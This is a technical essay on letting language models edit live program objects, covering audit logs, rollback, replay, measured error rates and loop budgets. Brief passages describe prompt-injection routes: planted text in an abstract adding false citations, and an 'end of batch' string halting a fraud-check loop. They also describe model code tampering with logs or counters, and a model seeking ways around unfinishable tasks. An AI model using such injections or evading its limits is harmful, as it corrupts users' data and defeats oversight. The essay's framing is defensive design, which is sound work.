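Few systems have a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep data between tasks, found one in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the area where current production software falls furthest short of the paper's proposed design.

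### When an undo comes too late

A rollback needs something to trigger it. Atomix rolls back after events such as a tool failure, a timeout or a failed check. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the checks to the programmer, and adding 5 to `edges[13]` causes none of these events unless the programmer has written a check that covers it. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that repairs cloud services and keeps or undoes each repair according to a severity score. That works for a service whose faults show up in measurements, but a citation graph has no score that gets worse when one citation is wrong. Someone could still find the error in a list of differences, but only by reading it carefully.

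Other code may also have used the wrong value already. If the program has ranked papers by popularity and emailed the ranking to subscribers, correcting `edges[13]` won't recalculate the ranking or recall the email. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) traces many failures to effects that become visible or irreversible before the whole task has settled. Even Atomix has this weakness with reversible effects, because a hotel, for example, receives the booking before the task commits. *Always-On Agents* suggests linking every outside action to the data that justified it. Someone who found a wrong citation could then trace it to a limited list of emails and payments that need correcting.

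### One complete audit record

Such links belong in an *audit trail*, a protected record of who or what changed which data, when, and on what instruction. The example below is a full record for adding 5 to `edges[14]`. The request, the data read, the effect and the values come from the run in Cheng and colleagues' paper, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 412, 7 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
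| Instruction | Version 3 of the programmer's prompt, with the request "Update the graph so paper 5 cites paper 14." from user 27 |
| Model | Claude-Sonnet-4-20250514, temperature 1 |
| Data read | `query`; the type and description of `graph`; all of `graph.nodes` and `graph.edges` |
| Effect requested | `Exec`, containing `graph.edges[14].add(5)` and `response = "Updated"` |
| Old values | `edges[14]` = {2, 7, 8, 13, 24}; `response` not set |
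| New values | `edges[14]` = {2, 5, 7, 8, 13, 24}; `response` = "Updated" |
| Other differences | New variable `nj__thought`; none in the graph |
| Check results | Papers 5 and 14 exist: passed. Citations rose from 148 to 149: passed |
| Approver | Curator 3, at 14:04:10, after viewing the old and new sets |
| Outcome | Committed |
| Previous record | Fingerprint of number 411 |

Each field records something an investigator might need later. If one model version turns out to confuse the direction of citations, the owner can search for all its edits. The data field shows whether the model's input included text from a stranger.

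In Nightjar, a log of effects alone would omit what the model read at the start, when the final version loads marked variables. The old and new values have to come from comparing the data before and after an effect, not from the effect's text, because a single `Exec` can change many objects.

The approval needs a narrow scope. In Cordon's model, it applies to one object, one action, one destination and one period, so a curator who approves one citation hasn't approved the next.

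### The model's explanation and the audit graph

In the printed run, the model's own account consists of the answer "Updated" and the plan in `nj__thought`. Storing this account would be simpler, but the answer doesn't prove that the edit was right, and the plan shows at most what the model intended, because the model wrote it before making the edit. Chen and colleagues leave such explanations out of Cordon's records, which contain results, operations and the links between them.

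Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, argue that recording operations is not enough. A log entry for a deleted file looks the same whether the user asked for the deletion or planted text induced it. To tell these apart, they want the record to include the model's goals, context and reasoning. Recording everything the model read partly meets this fair objection, since the system can do that without relying on the model. The model's stated reasoning may still give an investigator a useful lead, provided the record marks it as a statement by the model.

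Their proposal, Agent-BOM, arranges the evidence as a graph with two layers. (BOM stands for "bill of materials", a list of components.) One layer contains the fixed parts, such as models, tools and stored memory, and the other contains the inputs, reasoning and actions from a run. An investigator starts at a suspicious point, traces its causes backwards and its consequences forwards, and then checks details such as permissions. For the sentence planted in paper 21's abstract, the investigator might start at the false citations in `edges[21]` and trace them back to the abstract. They would then follow the citations forward to the popularity ranking, and check whether the abstract's author had any authority to change the citations.

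Li and colleagues compare Agent-BOM with nine other kinds of record on six questions:

- where a risk entered
- how it developed
- whether it persisted
- whether it spread to other agents
- why the harmful action happened
- what damage it did

The Agent-BOM paper rates only its own method as fully covering all six, and ordinary logs as partly covering three. It also uses the method to reconstruct four staged attacks on an agent system called OpenClaw. This shows that the method can work, but four known attacks are too few to show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one.

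### Protecting the log

Nightjar's `Exec` runs inside the program's process. If the log is a Python list in that process, or a file that the process can rewrite, the model's code can alter it, either by accident or because of instructions planted in the model's input. A safer design sends each record to a separate service, under a different account, that allows new records but no changes to old ones. The program should send the requested effect before running it and the result afterwards, so that the request is still logged if the code crashes the process.

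A *hash* makes tampering visible. It is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly gives a different fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint h depends on its content r and on the fingerprint before it:

h(n) = H(r(n), h(n − 1))

If someone alters record 300, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the owner should regularly save the latest one somewhere else.

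The fingerprints can't show that a record was true when it was written. In a Nightjar program, code that compares the old and new graphs would share memory with the model's code, so the model's code could in principle interfere with the comparison. Running the comparison in the separate service would be safer.

The log also has to survive a rollback, because restoring a snapshot that included the log would erase the evidence of the mistake. *VST* (2026) describes a financial research system that deletes a failed attempt's temporary data but keeps its audit record, marked as rolled back.

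The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Why a run is hard to repeat

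An investigator who finds a wrong edit may want to reproduce it by running the program again. Ordinary code usually behaves the same way when it starts from the same data, but a language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so a second run may not make the same edit. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token i a score z(i), the probability of choosing that token is proportional to e^(z(i)/T). As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token gets almost all the probability.

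Cheng and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 1 and repeated some with GPT-4.1 at 0. Nightjar's pass rate was almost the same (0.77 compared with 0.78), but they note that even temperature 0 doesn't make a closed model deterministic. Such a model runs on the provider's computers, where other requests being processed at the same time can slightly change how numbers are rounded. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and one different token can lead to a different edit.

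To get round this, they suggest either running an open model at temperature 0 on hardware where the programmer can control the remaining sources of variation, or storing the model's responses. Nightjar already has a cache that saves each response with the complete history of effects that led to it. When an identical history occurs again, the program uses the stored response instead of calling the model. Replaying the edit to the citation graph would produce the same reads in the same order, followed by the same `graph.edges[14].add(5)`.

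Replay works only if it starts from the original snapshot. If someone has since added paper 9 to `edges[14]`, the model's first read of the citations returns a different result, and the stored responses no longer match the history after that point. External calls need stored results too, or the replay will send the same email again.

Replaying stored responses can reproduce a mistake exactly, but it can't show how likely the model is to repeat the mistake or whether a reworded prompt would prevent it. The programmer needs many fresh responses, each starting from the same snapshot, to find out.

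## How often models make wrong edits, and whether anyone notices

Many fresh runs from the same starting point can be used to estimate two numbers that matter to all four views. These are q, the probability that an edit is wrong, and d, the share of wrong edits that a person or a program catches before they do harm. The probability that an edit is wrong and goes uncaught is q × (1 − d). If 2% of edits are wrong and half of those are caught, 1,000 edits leave ten uncaught mistakes.

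Shared program state requires a low q, because each edit takes effect at once and the handler checks little of its content. Isolated program state can tolerate a higher q if ordinary code rejects bad replies, but copying the data out and back must not create more errors than the checks remove. Compiling the model's code first is worthwhile if a compiler can find many of its errors, such as misspelled names. Making changes reversible tolerates the most errors, provided someone notices them before other work builds on them.

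The evidence on how often models make wrong edits comes mainly from two teams. Cheng and colleagues tested edits to live objects on a small scale, and a team at Microsoft Research tested many more models and tasks, but on text documents. There is much less evidence on how often anyone notices the wrong edits.

### The citation graph, small and large

On the 25-paper citation graph, Cheng and colleagues report a pass rate of 0.83 for Nightjar and 0.33 for the schema version, which writes out the whole graph again whenever it changes. They attribute the gap to that rewriting, but it can't be the whole explanation. Only two of the six test requests change the graph (adding a citation and removing paper 0). Three are questions, and the last is a request to exit. The schema version failed four requests, so at least two of its failures came from requests that didn't involve changing the graph.

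Counting is a likely cause of those. One question is how many papers cite paper 19. A model with only the printed graph has to find the right entry and count nine numbers without running code, while Nightjar's model can run `len(graph.edges[19])`. If so, part of Nightjar's lead comes from computing with the data, and an isolated program could get some of the same benefit by offering the model a counting function.

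The schema version scored the same in every run, whereas Nightjar's score had a standard deviation of 0.12. If each request counts as one test, Nightjar's average of five out of six means that, since its score varied, at least one run passed all six requests and at least one failed two or more. A programmer who tried the Nightjar program once before releasing it might have seen a perfect run. A program that fails the same number of requests every time is worse, but its faults are easier to find in testing.

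Cheng and colleagues then repeated the six requests on larger and larger graphs, using GPT-4.1, with five runs at each size. Below about 100 papers, the copying version was generally faster and cheaper, though less accurate. Its input grew with the graph, and beyond 1,000 papers it no longer fitted into the model's context window, so the copying version couldn't answer any request. Nightjar passes the model a reference a few digits long, whatever the graph's size, and the model looks up only the parts it needs. Its costs therefore rose more slowly, and even the version with the six narrow effects could answer requests about graphs too large to copy.

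This is a limit on copying whole objects, but not a dangerous one, because a program that can't answer anything is hard to overlook. Errors on small graphs are more worrying, because the copying version returns a well-formed graph that looks complete but may be missing a citation.

### What went wrong in 250 runs

Cheng and colleagues also examined why Nightjar programs failed across their whole benchmark, with 125 runs per model. They assigned one main cause to every run that fell short of a perfect score.

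| Outcome of the run | Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 82 (65.6%) | 69 (55.2%) |
| Wrong reasoning or arithmetic | 41 (32.8%) | 47 (37.6%) |
| Wrong operation on program state | 1 (0.8%) | 5 (4.0%) |
| Gave up after an error | 0 | 4 (3.2%) |
| Made-up data | 1 (0.8%) | 0 |

The top row is much lower than Nightjar's average pass rates of 0.85 and 0.78 because the pass rate gives partial credit. A run of the citation program that handles five requests out of six adds 0.83 to the average but counts as a failure in this table. We can calculate from both figures that the imperfect runs passed about 56% of their tests with Sonnet 4 and 51% with GPT-4.1. Partial credit makes sense for comparing systems, but someone whose data the program edits will care more about the top row, since a single failed test can mean a wrong record.

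The benchmark classifies failures by cause, not by what happened to the data, so its low figures for wrong operations on program state may leave out some wrong edits. For example, one of its programs checks the claims in a text and appends the verdicts to a list. If the model misjudges a claim and appends the wrong verdict, the failure is classed as wrong reasoning, even though the list now contains a false entry. The share of runs with a wrong edit could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% to 34.4% for Sonnet 4, and from 4.0% to 44.8% for GPT-4.1, counting only the errors that the tests could reveal. The low figures do suggest that models usually carry out a chosen edit correctly, which is encouraging for direct access, but Sonnet 4's figure is based on one run in 125, too few to give a reliable rate.

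Most of those reasoning errors would happen without direct access too, since a model that misjudges a claim will also put the wrong verdict into a form. But with direct access, the verdict reaches the live list without passing through any code that might check it.

The models rarely gave up when they failed, which would at least have shown that something was wrong. Sonnet 4 gave up in none of its 43 failed runs, and GPT-4.1 in four of its 56. In the other 95 failures, the model did something wrong without abandoning the task. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of these later crashed the program, so the exact share of silent failures is unknown.

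For one model, however, the count of error messages sets a lower limit on how many failures produced no error. Sonnet 4 received only 11 error messages in all 125 runs. Even if each had occurred in a different failed run, 32 of the 43 failed runs would have contained none. So in at least 74% of Sonnet 4's failures, every effect it issued went through without an error.

GPT-4.1 received 323 messages, and 219 of them were about using the wrong kind of effect, such as `Eval` for a statement that needed `Exec`. This is how it responded:

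| Response to an error message | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 199 |
| Ignored the message and did something else | 59 |
| Found another way to the same result | 34 |
| Tried again | 22 |
| Never recovered | 9 |

A model can ignore a message and still get the right result, because the step may not have mattered. But with 59 messages ignored, 18% of the total, a designer can't assume a model will act on a refusal. If the handler rejects an edit and the model moves on, the program will be missing that edit unless something else checks for it.

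### The failed run, step by step

In the one run that Cheng and colleagues print in full, the model was again asked to make paper 5 cite paper 14. It failed, but none of the 21 effects raised an error.

1. The model reads the request, the description of the graph, and all the papers and citations.
2. It checks that papers 5 and 14 both exist. They do.
3. It checks whether 14 is in `edges[5]`. It is, because paper 14 already cites paper 5.
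4. It reads out the ten papers in `edges[5]`, twice.
5. It looks for the words "break" and "terminate" in the request and doesn't find them.
6. It stores the ten numbers in `response` and finishes.

Cheng and colleagues describe this as a reversed edit, but the record of effects contains no write to the graph. The graph would look the same either way, because 14 was already in `edges[5]` and adding it again would have changed nothing. A reversed edit can be distinguished from no edit only by checking the record. Cheng and colleagues had that record, knew the right answer, and knew that the run had failed. An ordinary user of the program might know the right answer, but would not have the record or know that the run had failed.

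The cause may be the graph's description, which uses only the terms "source" and "target" for the nodes. Many people would draw a citation as an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one, but this program stores it the other way round. The programmer's prompt explains the direction, but the model still got it wrong. The same misreading would produce a wrong answer to the question about how many papers cite both paper 7 and paper 5. The correct answer is zero, because no paper cites paper 7. A model that reads the links backwards would find two papers, 9 and 12, and that answer looks no more suspicious than the correct one.

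Checking its own work wouldn't necessarily have helped the model, because a check based on the same misreading would confirm the mistake. In the successful run, the model reads back `edges[14]` after the edit, and the new member is there. In the failed run, it reads back `edges[5]` and 14 is there, so the edit appears correct. Ordinary code could have exposed the error, because the short version of the program at the front of the paper always prints the papers that cite paper 14, and paper 5 would have been missing from that line after this run.

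### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tests what happens when a model edits the same documents many times, which the graph experiments are too small to show. Microsoft Research released the paper's benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. It has 310 sets of working files from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

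In such a test, it is hard to know the correct result without paying experts to write it. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing edits that can be undone. For example, a model receives the accounts of a non-profit organisation and splits them into one file per type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into a single list in date order. A perfect model would recover the original document, so any difference from it is an error.

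For each field, the researchers wrote code that turns the document into structured data and scores how closely it matches the original, from 0 to 100%. In a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips make up the other 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't. The researchers tested 19 models, and each test consisted of ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The original documents were a few thousand tokens each, and the model also received some related files that it didn't need.

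| Model | Score after 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Runs that lost 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The top three models lost about a quarter of the score on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. A model would return a document almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Such drops account for at least 80% of the total loss for every model, so a reviewer who checks a few early edits and finds them perfect has learned little about the later ones.

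Scores depended heavily on the field. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models ended with at least 98%, the score at which the researchers consider a model ready for unsupervised work. In every other field, no more than half of the models reached that score, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Four GPT models did worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, even though such tools let a model change one line and leave the rest of the file untouched. Scores fell by an average of six points, with GPT 5.4 dropping from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models had to read two to five times as much input, and they often rewrote files themselves instead of using code. GPT-4.1, which lost nine points, used code for only 10% of its edits, while GPT 5.4 used it for 45%. The researchers describe their tool system as basic and say no short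 program can complete the tasks, so a better system might reverse the result. Still, the result shows that giving a model precise editing tools is not enough if it doesn't use them.

Longer documents and unneeded files made the results worse. In a separate test with five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% after ten round trips when the document had about 1,000 tokens, and 59.9% when it had 10,000. Removing the unneeded files from the main test raised the model's score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

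These round-trip scores don't show whether the forward edit or the reverse edit caused the damage. They may also slightly understate the real error rates, because a model that does only part of the forward edit has less to undo. The researchers had GPT 5.4 check about 12,400 individual steps, and it classed 16.7% of them as only partly carried out.

However, the test is deliberately hard. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which followed discussion of the paper, describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well information survives long tasks, and as part of an effort to understand the gap between strong benchmark results and certain real-world tasks. GPT 5.4's score of 71.5% therefore doesn't mean that office users lose over a quarter of their documents. The score will also probably be out of date soon. GPT 4o and GPT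 5.4, both in the test, came out only 16 months apart, in November 2024 and March 2026, and newer models have appeared since. If the improvement between models has continued, the newer ones lose less.

### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over many edits, as they do over the many citations in a copied graph. If each edit is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that n edits are all correct is

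(1 − q)^n.

If a model gets 1% of its edits wrong, a run of ten edits has a 90% chance of being entirely correct, and a run of 100 has a 37% chance.

DELEGATE-52's results can test this reasoning. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip. If each later round trip had also kept 94.3% of what was left, its score after ten would have been 0.943^10, or about 56%, but it was 71.5%. The formula also underestimates the other leading models' scores. It predicts 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 80.9%, and 55% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which scored 73.1%.

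The comparison is a little loose because a similarity score isn't a probability. Large drops allow a stricter test, because a run either has one or doesn't. In 13.9% of runs, GPT 5.4's score dropped by ten points or more in the first round trip. If every round trip had the same independent risk, 78% of runs (1 − 0.861^10) would have had at least one such drop after ten round trips, but 55.2% did.

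One reason is that some documents are harder than others. Suppose that half of them survive every round trip intact, while the other half keep only 88.6% each time. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as for GPT 5.4. After ten, the easy half is still at 100% and the hard half has dropped to 30%, so the average is 65%, rather than the 56% you would get by compounding the 94.3% average. Whenever risk is concentrated in some documents or some kinds of request, compounding the average error rate overstates how quickly the whole collection deteriorates and understates the damage to the hard cases.

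Repetition also helps explain why the decline slowed without stopping. After 50 round trips, GPT 5.4 scored 58.7%, when the formula would have predicted about 5%. Most sets of files came with fewer than ten different tasks, so later round trips often repeated earlier ones. In a smaller test, GPT 5.4's score fell only from 94.0% to 87.1% when it repeated a single task ten times, but from 94.7% to 66.9% when it rotated through different tasks on the same files. The researchers conclude that each new kind of edit brings its own kinds of error, while a repeated edit settles into a fairly stable cycle.

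In the citation program, then, the thousandth request to add a citation probably carries less new risk than the first request of an unfamiliar kind. A programmer who measures q only on simple additions will underestimate it for a program that accepts anything users type.

The formula also gives only the probability that no error has occurred yet. After the first wrong edit, errors are no longer independent, because later answers rely on the damaged graph.

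### From documents to live objects

Editing a document is harder in most respects than editing a live object. A model without tools has to write out the whole document again to change one line, so any edit can introduce errors elsewhere. This is much closer to the schema version of the citation program than to Nightjar.

The tasks also differ, since many DELEGATE-52 edits reorganise an entire document, while adding a citation is a small local change. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying tended to score lower, and tasks that involved local changes to text tended to score higher. These correlations were weak (at most 0.08 in either direction), but scores also fell steadily with the number of different operations in a task, from 94.0% for one to 82.6% for five. Removing paper 0, which takes ten deletions, is closer to the hard end of this range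 than adding one citation is.

The near-perfect Python scores are encouraging, but they concern the text of Python programs, not the objects of a running program. GPT 5.2 also did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, and this finding probably carries over best to running programs. There is less reason to expect good results with objects that contain customers' letters or meeting notes than with a highly structured object such as a dictionary of paper numbers.

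Live objects are more dangerous than documents in one respect, because other code may use a damaged object immediately, while a damaged document stays in its file until somebody opens it.

### Finding the errors

DELEGATE-52 gives some reason to doubt that having another model check the edit is a good way to raise d. It had GPT 5.4 rate, from 0 to 100, how closely the meanings matched in 9,851 pairs of original and reconstructed documents, then compared those ratings with the scores from its field-specific code. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put every case in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.63. It fell to 0.47 for the roughly 4,600 pairs of similar length, where missing text no longer made the difference obvious. At that level, the model's ratings explain less than a quarter of the variation in the code's scores.

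Models used as judges also tended to give high ratings to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors. They had both versions to compare, whereas someone who opens only the edited file does not. Model reviewers might do better if they had to list every changed number, or check one change against one instruction, instead of rating the whole document as they did in this test.

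Ordinary code can compare live objects directly. The Microsoft researchers had to write a separate program for each of 52 fields to turn text into data, but the citation graph is already data, and Python can compare two sets exactly. Benchmarks that compare a database before and after an agent's work, such as *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* and *One Success Isn't Reliability*, also rely on having data that code can compare directly.

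The comparison is between R, the list of changes the request requires, and M, the list of changes the model made. A change in R but not in M is missing, and a change in M but not in R is unrequested. If the request is to make paper 5 cite paper 14, R has one entry, "add 5 to `edges[14]`".

| What the model did | Missing changes | Unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Added 5 to `edges[14]` | None | None |
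| Added 5 to `edges[13]` instead | 5 in `edges[14]` | 5 in `edges[13]` |
| Added 5 to `edges[14]` and dropped 24 | None | 24 gone from `edges[14]` |
| Changed nothing, as in the printed failure | 5 in `edges[14]` | None |

A test that only checks whether 5 is now in `edges[14]` would pass both the first and third rows. Collateral edits are a gap in what is known about direct access. Cheng and colleagues don't count them as a separate type of failure, so their results can't show how often Nightjar's model changed data that it should have left alone.

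Comparing states doesn't detect an email sent along the way, or a wrong value that the model corrected before it finished. It also works poorly for requests with several acceptable outcomes. "Remove the least useful papers" has no single correct R, so a strict comparison would mark a reasonable choice as an error.

The larger problem is that R is known only in tests. A benchmark's designers know R because they wrote the task or, in DELEGATE-52, because the document should return to its starting point. When a real user makes a new request, the program can compute M, but nobody has written down R. If ordinary code could always work out R from the request, the program wouldn't need a model, so someone has to read M and judge it against what the user meant.

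How well people notice models' wrong edits is largely unknown, because these experiments measured only the models' errors. A single new citation takes a moment to check, but a request to merge duplicate records in a large database could produce thousands of lines, and a reviewer who has found the first 50 correct may well approve the rest unread.

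## What happens when the model decides whether a loop continues or stops

Both versions of the citation program let the model decide when the loop ends, through a `break` in Nightjar and a stop flag in the schema version. If the model ends the loop early, a list of changes won't include the records the loop never reached, so a reviewer who reads every line still won't see them.

### Four kinds of failure

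Suppose an online shop uses a prompt to collect orders from the day's emails, and the last email is an automatic message that closes the day.

```
def collect(emails):
    orders = []
    for email in emails:
        """prompt
        Add any order in <email> to <orders>.
        Break if <email> closes the day.
        """
    save(orders)
```

If a customer signs off with "That's everything for today, thanks", the model might mistake this for the closing message and end the loop. The loop has then *stopped early*, and the program misses the orders in all the later emails. Someone could also cause this deliberately. If the loop were checking payments for fraud, writing "end of batch" in one payment's description might keep the model from checking the rest.

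The opposite failure is a loop that *never stops*.

```
while True:
    """prompt
    Improve <summary> and save it as <:summary>.
    Break when it needs no more changes.
    """
```

A model that decides whether a text needs another revision can keep a loop running, because it can nearly always find another word to change. A model with live access to the list that a `for` loop is going through can also prolong the loop without deciding whether to stop. For example, if an email contains two orders and the model appends the second to `emails` as a new entry, Python will visit that entry too. Removing an entry during the loop can make Python skip the next one. Looping over a copy, `list(emails)`, avoids both problems.

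A model can also take the *wrong branch*.

```
for email in emails:
    """prompt
    Continue if <email> cancels an order.
    """
    ship(email)
```

If the model misses a cancellation, the shop sends the goods anyway. The model can do similar damage by choosing the wrong label. In `collect`, a `return` at the closing message would end the loop at the right email but also exit the function, so `save(orders)` would never run.

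The last kind of failure concerns errors.

```
"""prompt
Convert the total in <invoice> to euros as <:total>.
Raise an error if the currency is unclear.
"""
```

The model might raise an error over a clear invoice and stop the whole batch. It might also fail to raise an error when it should. For example, if a "$100" invoice could be from the United States or Canada, a model that guesses the currency will leave a plausible number in `total` even if the guess is wrong.

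Ordinary code can also hide errors. In LACUNA, a `try` block around one model call also catches compilation failures from any calls nested inside it. Zhao and colleagues warn that these failures may be unrelated to the outer call's purpose, so the program could run its fallback code for the wrong reason.

### Why early stopping is hard to notice

People usually notice an endless loop because the program hangs and the bill grows, and an unnecessary error produces a message. A loop that stops early is harder to notice. Every order in the resulting list is correct and the program saves the list as usual, so nobody can tell that orders are missing without knowing how many there should be.

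Even a small error rate can make a loop likely to stop early. If the model has a 0.5% chance of wrongly breaking at each record, a loop over 200 records has about a 37% chance (0.995^200) of reaching the end. Errors compound in the same way over repeated edits, but each mistake here does more damage, because a wrong `break` loses all the remaining records instead of the single record lost to a wrong `continue`.

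| Chance of the mistake at each record | Loops that reach the end | Records missed on average, wrong `break` | Records missed on average, wrong `continue` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 114 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 74 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 19 of 200 | 0.2 of 200 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 2 of 200 | 0.02 of 200 |

To finish 99% of such loops, the model could make the mistake only about once in 20,000 records.

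The table assumes that every record carries the same risk. If one record always makes the model stop early and the other 199 never do, the average risk is still 0.5%, but the loop never reaches the end, even if it is run again.

### What Nightjar enforces and what it only requests

Python has no `goto` command, so Nightjar rewrites the program's source code and uses `try` blocks as labels. Nightjar enforces only which labels a jump can use at each prompt.

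Nightjar's standing instructions require the model to use `break` "if and only if" the programmer's prompt mentions it and its conditions are met. They also include the line "You are a failure if you choose the wrong tool to use." Code that checks those conditions would be hard to write, because the programmer states them in everyday language and relies on the model to interpret them.

A model can also turn such a condition into a poor test. In the failed run that Cheng and colleagues print, the model searched for the words "break" and "terminate". The search gave the right answer in that run, but the test request to exit, "Exit, please.", contains neither word, so a model that relied on this search alone would have kept the loop going.

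The instructions for some earlier versions of Nightjar may have encouraged the model to swallow errors. The instructions were to avoid raising errors unless the prompt called for one, and to do "whatever it takes" to complete the computation. The final version's instructions leave this out.

### How often agents stop at the wrong time

Most of the evidence comes from MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in systems where several models work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced the list and more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven systems. Three of the failures concern loops. Cemri, Pan and Stoica, of the MAST team at Berkeley, describe them as looping, failing to stop and giving up too soon.

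Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists repeated steps as the most common of the 14, at 15.7%, and failing to recognise when to stop as the third, at 12.4%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts stopping too soon at 6.2%, but its overall percentages are identical to MAST's, so they are probably not new data. These three figures seem to be shares of all the failures the team labelled, not of all runs. If so, about a third of the failures involved repeating steps or ending at the wrong time.

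Failing to stop was therefore about twice as common as stopping too soon, but the balance differed between systems. Buteau notes in *multi agent systems fail like organizations* that AppWorld often stopped too soon, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. The systems ran on different benchmarks, so their overall failure rates, from 41% to 86.7%, can't be used to rank them. MAST describes whole conversations between models, so it can't give the probability of a wrong `break` at a single record.

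Repeated steps are a poor sign of a runaway loop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST's labels to newer models investigating technical faults. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A monitor that ended every run at the first repeated step would have cut off most of the successful runs.

Asking a second model to confirm that the work is finished may not solve the problem either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists premature consensus and models ignoring each other's corrections as causes of failure.

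### Why no test can settle the question in advance

It would be convenient to have a program that inspects any piece of code and reports whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program can exist. Suppose somebody claims to have written one, called `halts(program, data)`, that always gives the right answer. We can then write this function:

```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
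        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` reports that `contrary(contrary)` finishes, the call enters an endless loop. If `halts` reports that it never finishes, the call skips the loop and finishes at once. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't always be right.

No test can tell for every program whether it will end, and this limit applies to model-written code because Nightjar's `Exec` accepts any Python. Tests can still work on particular programs. A language that allowed only loops over fixed lists and didn't let functions call themselves would guarantee that every program ends.

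LACUNA gives no such guarantee, because a model's code can call the model again, and the code from that call can do the same. An agent's loop in LACUNA works this way, with each round ending in a new call until the model has enough information to return a result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nothing limits the depth of these calls in advance, and that a hard task and an accidental endless recursion can look alike from outside. LACUNA therefore counts nested calls as it runs and raises an exception at a limit that the programmer can set or omit.

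When a prompt decides when to break, even a complete analysis of the code can't show whether the loop will end, because that depends on the model's answers. If the model had at least a 10% chance of breaking in each round, independently of the others, the loop would end within ten rounds on average. But if nothing changes between rounds, a model that has misread the condition once will probably misread it again. Nightjar's response cache could make this certain, because an unchanged program would get the same decision to continue every time.

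### Budgets and completeness checks

Programmers limit how long a model-controlled loop may run because nobody can be sure in advance that it will end. The published tests of Nightjar and LACUNA all used such limits, most of them set far above normal use.

| Test | Limits | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Nightjar, 25 benchmark programs | 300 effects; 1,000 seconds | 9 effects (Sonnet 4) or 17 (GPT-4.1) |
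| Nightjar, large citation graphs | 100 steps per request, to limit cost | Not reported |
| LACUNA, research questions | 128 nested calls; 600 seconds | 5.9 rounds (DeepSeek) |
| LACUNA, customer service | 200 steps; 40 user turns; 500 tool calls | 5.7 turns and 26.7 tool calls (DeepSeek, retail) |

In the final version of Nightjar, the longest run used 33 effects with Sonnet 4 and 96 with GPT-4.1, or 149 in the repeat at temperature 0. Some runs of less developed versions reached 300, including runs of the version with the six narrow effects. Cheng and colleagues say the model spent extra time in that version looking for ways around tasks it couldn't complete. A stuck model can keep issuing valid effects indefinitely, so a limit may be the only thing that ends the run.

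A limit on the number of effects won't stop every infinite loop. A single `Exec` that contains `while True: pass` counts as one effect and never returns. If the limit applies to each prompt separately, it also won't stop an outer loop in which every prompt finishes normally but none issues a `break`. A time limit stops both loops, provided the timer runs in a separate process that can shut the program down.

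The program also needs a cost limit, because a run's cost grows faster than its length. The model rereads the whole history for every new effect. If each step adds 200 tokens, the model reads 200 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. That is 9,000 tokens for nine steps and about 9 million for 300. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the short run costs about 2 cents and the long one about $18, though discounts for repeated text can reduce the difference. The published tests can't show what an unlimited run would cost, because they all stopped at their limits.

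If the program enforces a limit on rounds by counting them in an ordinary variable, code that the model sends through `Exec` may be able to reset the count. It is safer to keep the count in the process that runs the timer.

A loop ended by a limit has stopped early, so the program should raise an error rather than carry on with whatever it has collected. Zhao and colleagues warn that a limit set too low can abort a legitimate long task. A programmer could start with a limit of a few times the longest successful run seen in testing and have a person look at any run that reaches it.

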